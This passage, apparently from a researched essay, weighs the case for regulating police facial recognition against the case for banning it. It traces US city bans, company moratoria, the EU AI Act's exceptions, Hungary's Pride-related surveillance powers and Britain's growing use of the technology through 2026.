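If protest were the only concern, a government could forbid police to use facial recognition at demonstrations and allow it elsewhere. In the London case, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, asked only for a stronger justification for using it at protests. But a rule about live cameras would not be enough. Moscow police began with pictures of Glukhin posted online, and New York police appear to have found Derrick Ingram by searching for his face after a protest. People considering going to a march would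 need to trust that nobody will search the footage afterwards.

### The case for rules

Police defend the technology first by pointing to arrests. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, the Met made more than 2,100 arrests and charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. One man arrested at the 2025 Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Neither of the Met's announcements gives the number of missing or vulnerable people it has found.

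Police also argue that the intrusion on everyone else is slight. The software deletes the templates of people who don't match and blurs their faces on screen, although the Met can keep the video for up to 31 days. The force says about 80% of Londoners support its use of the cameras.

The arrests are a real benefit, but it is unclear how large. The Met scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and it has not shown how many of the people arrested it would have caught anyway. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police wanted to check whether some of them were complying with court orders, which is a different purpose from catching fugitives. At the 2025 Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their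 conditions.

The scholarly case for regulating step by step begins with the faults that researchers found. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the Met's trials unlawful. They criticised the lack of an explicit legal basis, vague watchlist criteria, out-of-date records, and the failure to consider less intrusive methods. Lawmakers and police can correct all of these faults, and Fussey and Murray took no position on whether police should use the technology at all.

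Some of the corrections have since been made, and anyone who said in 2019 that those particular problems could not be fixed was too pessimistic. The Met's 2024 policy contains the rules the Court of Appeal demanded on who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can go. Met officers must now refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. The false alert rate has also fallen.

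Campaigners reply that safeguards weaken over time. Carlo warned the High Court that police could later upgrade ordinary security cameras to recognise faces. The judges declined to consider this, or the consequences of permanent cameras like those recently installed in Croydon, because they would have had to speculate. Courts normally avoid speculation, but this means judges review each expansion only after it has happened, and may treat the previous ruling as their starting point. The judges in 2026 did much the same when they saw no reason to depart from *Bridges* on how intrusive the technology is, although the watchlists were about twenty times as long.

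The record since 2020 only partly supports this reply, because the written rules have become stricter while the scale of use has grown. The rules are mostly the Met's own, so the Met can rewrite them. An act of Parliament would be harder to loosen, which is a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for a ban, since a later parliament could repeal a ban too. The best practical argument for a ban is probably that people can see when police break it, whereas a breach of a rule about watchlists or thresholds may never be discovered.

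Amnesty also replies that making facial recognition more accurate does not remove the harm of surveillance. This seems right, because a system that never made a mistake would be even better at identifying everyone at a protest. So the fall in false alerts doesn't answer the privacy objection, but error rates, which campaigners often cite, are also a poor reason for a ban meant to last however good the software becomes. The case for a permanent ban depends on whether police wrong an innocent person by scanning their face and deleting the data a moment later, and better software will not settle that question. The Court of Appeal thought the harm to Bridges was negligible.

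## How did the bans fare?

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have not adopted the ban that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch asked for. A few American cities came closest, but their laws apply only within those cities. The EU forbids police to use live facial recognition in public except in three situations. In Britain, police scan more faces every year, and the government plans to regulate the practice rather than end it. The table compares what the campaigners wanted with the rules in late 2026. Its American example is Portland, Oregon, which had the strictest of the early American bans.

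| Part of the demand | Portland, Oregon | EU AI Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live use by police in public | Forbidden | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Allowed |
| No retrospective searches by police | Forbidden | Allowed under conditions | Allowed |
| No use by private companies in public places | Forbidden in most businesses open to the public | Outside the ban, but data protection law applies | Allowed under data protection law |
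| No sale or export | No ban | No ban | No ban |

### American cities

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland in July. All three acted about a year before Amnesty called for a ban, so they influenced Amnesty rather than the other way round. In September 2020, Portland banned its own departments from using facial recognition, effective immediately, and banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public from January 2021. The ban on business use covered the shops and landlords that Amnesty's June 2020 demand had left out.

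San Francisco soon found that its ordinance was worded too broadly. It made iPhones that city departments already owned illegal, because they unlock by verifying a face. The supervisors amended the ordinance in December 2019 so that staff could keep the phones, although they still had to type a passcode.

Evasion has been a bigger problem, because officers could get round the bans by asking another force to run a search. Douglas MacMillan and colleagues at the Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had passed its own restrictions in 2020, received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 22,000 searches that New York's police ran between 2016 and 2019, so the bans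 probably did prevent a lot of use.

Other places later loosened their bans. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, its council let police request searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the police had gone well beyond that, receiving live alerts for about two years from a private network with more than 200 facial recognition cameras. The superintendent had paused the arrangement only that April. Virginia banned almost all local police use of the technology in 2021 and replaced the ban with rules a year later.

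City councils also have no power over federal agencies, so a city ordinance cannot stop immigration agents from using Mobile Fortify, a phone app they began using in 2025 to identify people they stop in the street. Members of Congress have introduced bills for a national moratorium several times since 2020, but none has passed.

By the end of 2025, New York, where Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, had not passed the ban the campaign wanted, and no known source records one since. The city requires businesses to post a sign if they collect biometric data from customers, and the state's education department banned facial recognition in schools in September 2023, but neither rule restricts the police.

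Amnesty had more success in court. In July 2021 it and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project sued the New York police for refusing to release records about the surveillance of the 2020 protests. A year later a state judge, Laurence Love, ordered the department to hand over about 2,700 documents, which it had said would be too burdensome to find. The ruling did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful, and the police could continue it.

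### The companies that stopped selling

In June 2020, the same week Amnesty made its demand, three large American companies announced their own halts. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, which looked like a permanent withdrawal. Amazon placed a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

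IBM's ban turned out to be the loosest. In August 2023 Mark Wilding of the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that the company had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including a system for matching faces. IBM replied that the platform was not for mass surveillance and that it had kept its word. Whether it had depends on how broadly one reads "general-purpose", the term IBM used in its pledge.

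Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024, however, the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that was starting to use Rekognition to sort through images and video. Microsoft has more clearly kept its promise, and has since changed the terms of its face recognition service to exclude American police. Congress has still not passed the law Microsoft was waiting for.

Even if all three companies had kept their promises strictly, police could have bought facial recognition elsewhere. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the web, kept selling to American police forces, and the Japanese company NEC supplied the live systems in London and South Wales. In 2025 Bacciarelli said that voluntary principles cannot replace regulation. She was talking about Google, but the history of these halts supports her point.

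### What the EU forbids

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The draft banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public, except to find victims of crime, prevent attacks and locate suspects in serious cases. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions. It also wanted to limit retrospective searches to serious crimes and require a judge's approval.

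National governments wanted the exceptions back, and they got them in the deal of December 2023. Amnesty International said Parliament had given up "an unconditional ban on live facial recognition". Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan argued that the organisation's research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories had shown that no safeguards could prevent the harm. The research is better evidence of what happens where safeguards are weak. It could not show that the EU's rules would fail, because none of those places had similar ones.

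The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Police may now use live identification in public only for these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find someone suspected of an offence on a fixed list, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

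A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours if the police could not wait. The country must also have passed its own law allowing such use. Without one, the ban has no exceptions there. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) therefore urges campaigners to lobby national parliaments, which may also pass stricter bans than the EU's.

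EDRi fears that the exceptions will have the opposite effect. It says that no EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public before, and that the Act gives governments a template for doing so. That could happen, but police had sometimes run trials without a law allowing them, and a force that sets up cameras to catch shoplifters now breaks a rule that carries large fines.

The Act treats retrospective searches much more leniently. It classes them as high-risk, so suppliers must have the systems independently checked and police must keep records. Police also need approval within 48 hours and may not carry out untargeted searches. But they need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time if they have objective evidence linking the person in the picture to an offence. This is the most common kind of search, and New York police seem to have used it to find Derrick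 Ingram. EDRi expected these rules to apply from about the middle of 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

The Act's definition of a public space excludes borders and migration detention centres, so the Act gives no protection there to the people whom the 2023 joint statement added to the campaign. EDRi is more hopeful about private companies. It argues that other law already forbids shops and stadiums from identifying people remotely, and that the Act confirms this. But the ban itself mentions only law enforcement, so a complaint against a supermarket would have to rest mainly on data protection law.

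The Act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI works. But it doesn't ban exports, so a European company may sell a police force abroad a system for uses that would be illegal at home. Amnesty called this "a dangerous double standard".

No known source links Bacciarelli to the Act. EDRi's guide lists more than a dozen people who worked with EDRi on biometrics. The list includes Hakobyan for Amnesty and Vidushi Marda, who leads REAL ML with Bacciarelli, but not Bacciarelli.

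### Hungary tests the ban

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law in a single day that seemed to defy the ban. The law prohibited events such as Budapest Pride and made taking part in one a petty offence, with fines that could be collected like taxes. Police had previously been able to use facial recognition only for petty offences punishable by detention. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, they could now use it for all petty offences, including jaywalking.

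None of the EU's three exceptions covers a peaceful march. In a legal analysis, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), EDRi and two civil liberties groups concluded that the Hungarian law probably broke the AI Act, and more than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. Biometric Update reported that the Commission was examining the plan.

The Hungarian authorities defended their system by saying it did not work in real time. If they were right, the ban did not apply, because it covers only live use. Civil liberties groups called this misleading, according to Kárpáti's summary of an EUobserver article in *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*. They argued that a search after a short delay still counts as live if it can influence how people behave in the street. The Act partly supports them, since its definition of real time includes short delays, so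 that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. But police who film a march and search the footage the next day face only the looser rules on retrospective searches, even though they can identify the same people and send them the same fines.

Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* gives an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 marchers, and the organisers gave a higher one. People saw vans with facial recognition cameras there and at the Pride march in Pécs, but it is not clear that police used the cameras to identify anyone. According to the article Kárpáti summarised, there were so many ordinary marchers that the authorities did not use their powers against them. They did prosecute organisers, including the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony.

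A different part of EU law ended those prosecutions. On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2021 law restricting what children could see about homosexuality and gender transition, which was the basis for the Pride ban. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the decision an important rejection of efforts to stigmatise LGBT people. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 4 June (Hamlin, 2026). By then Viktor Orbán had lost the April election to Péter Magyar.

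The police allowed the 2026 march on 27 June, but the ban was still law. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union warned that police could use it again whenever the political situation changed. He suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on the prime minister's orders and allowed the next one because the government had changed (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*).

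On 13 October 2026, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the 2021 law, according to Wells's *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán* (2026). Neither that article nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions a repeal of the assembly ban or of the wider facial recognition powers. Because the assembly ban refers back to the deleted restrictions, it has probably lost most of its force. The facial recognition powers do not depend on those restrictions, and as far as is known, Hungarian police can still use them to identify people for offences such as jaywalking.

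The AI Act has so far made no visible difference in Hungary. ECNL wrote in 2026, a year after the Hungarian law passed, that police use of facial recognition there "remains unchallenged", and there is no known penalty or court case under the Act. The Commission may have been waiting to see what the new government would do. But a ban that the EU did not publicly enforce against such an open challenge offers little protection to people where the police are more discreet.

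### Britain expands

British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. They scanned 1.7 million in London alone in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch's *England*. At least 14 forces in England and Wales have used the technology, and in January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total to 50.

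The number of arrests per face scanned varies greatly from place to place. Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. That is about one for every 19,000 faces, compared with roughly one for every 3,000 by the Met. Statewatch gives only 44 arrests for the London scans of early 2026, which is hard to believe because a single trial in Croydon, south London, led to 173 between October 2025 and March 2026.

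In Croydon the Met fixed cameras to lampposts in the town centre and switched them on when officers were nearby to make stops. The cameras scanned almost half a million faces and, the Met says, gave one false alert. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras without figures for a similar town centre that had none. The Met had not released its full evaluation by June 2026.

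In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition to police a protest for the first time. It placed the cameras in Camden, on a route people were likely to take to Unite the Kingdom, a march organised by the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson. South Wales Police had already scanned a crowd of protesters in 2018, when Edward Bridges was demonstrating against the arms trade. A further expansion in London was announced in June. The Met also took its cameras back to the Notting Hill Carnival that summer, a year after Human Rights Watch and ten other groups had asked it not to. It stopped 86 registered sex offenders there and arrested seven.

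Opponents had hoped the courts would slow police use of facial recognition. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission said the Met's policy was unlawful because it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The regulator's opinion was not binding, and the commission joined Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's case so that a court could decide. The High Court ruled against Thompson and Carlo in 2026, and the Met has treated the judgment as approval to continue.

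The Home Office held a consultation from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the government then promised a legal framework for facial recognition as part of a Police Reform Bill. The Home Office published its conclusions on 4 November 2026 in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, which proposes specific legal powers for police and other public bodies, with an independent regulator to oversee them. Police would have to follow a statutory code and use only systems that independent testers had checked for bias. If a force persistently broke the rules, the regulator could ask a court to stop it using the technology. Businesses would get a separate code.

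The main limit on live use would be that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area. In a busy town centre that is nearly always true, so the rule may exclude very little, depending on how the code defines "wanted" and how much evidence officers need. The Home Office's announcement does not mention approval by a judge, which the EU requires and which Big Brother Watch, Liberty and their allies had asked for in June. It also does not limit the cameras to serious crimes. The rules would prohibit much less than Statewatch wanted when it told the consultation that police use "should be prohibited in most cases".

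In November the government was still saying it intended to introduce the legislation, so police continue to rely on common law powers, data protection law and their own policies. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine police technology, including live facial recognition and concerns about bias. The committee plans to ask whether the new tools are delivering the benefits police expect.
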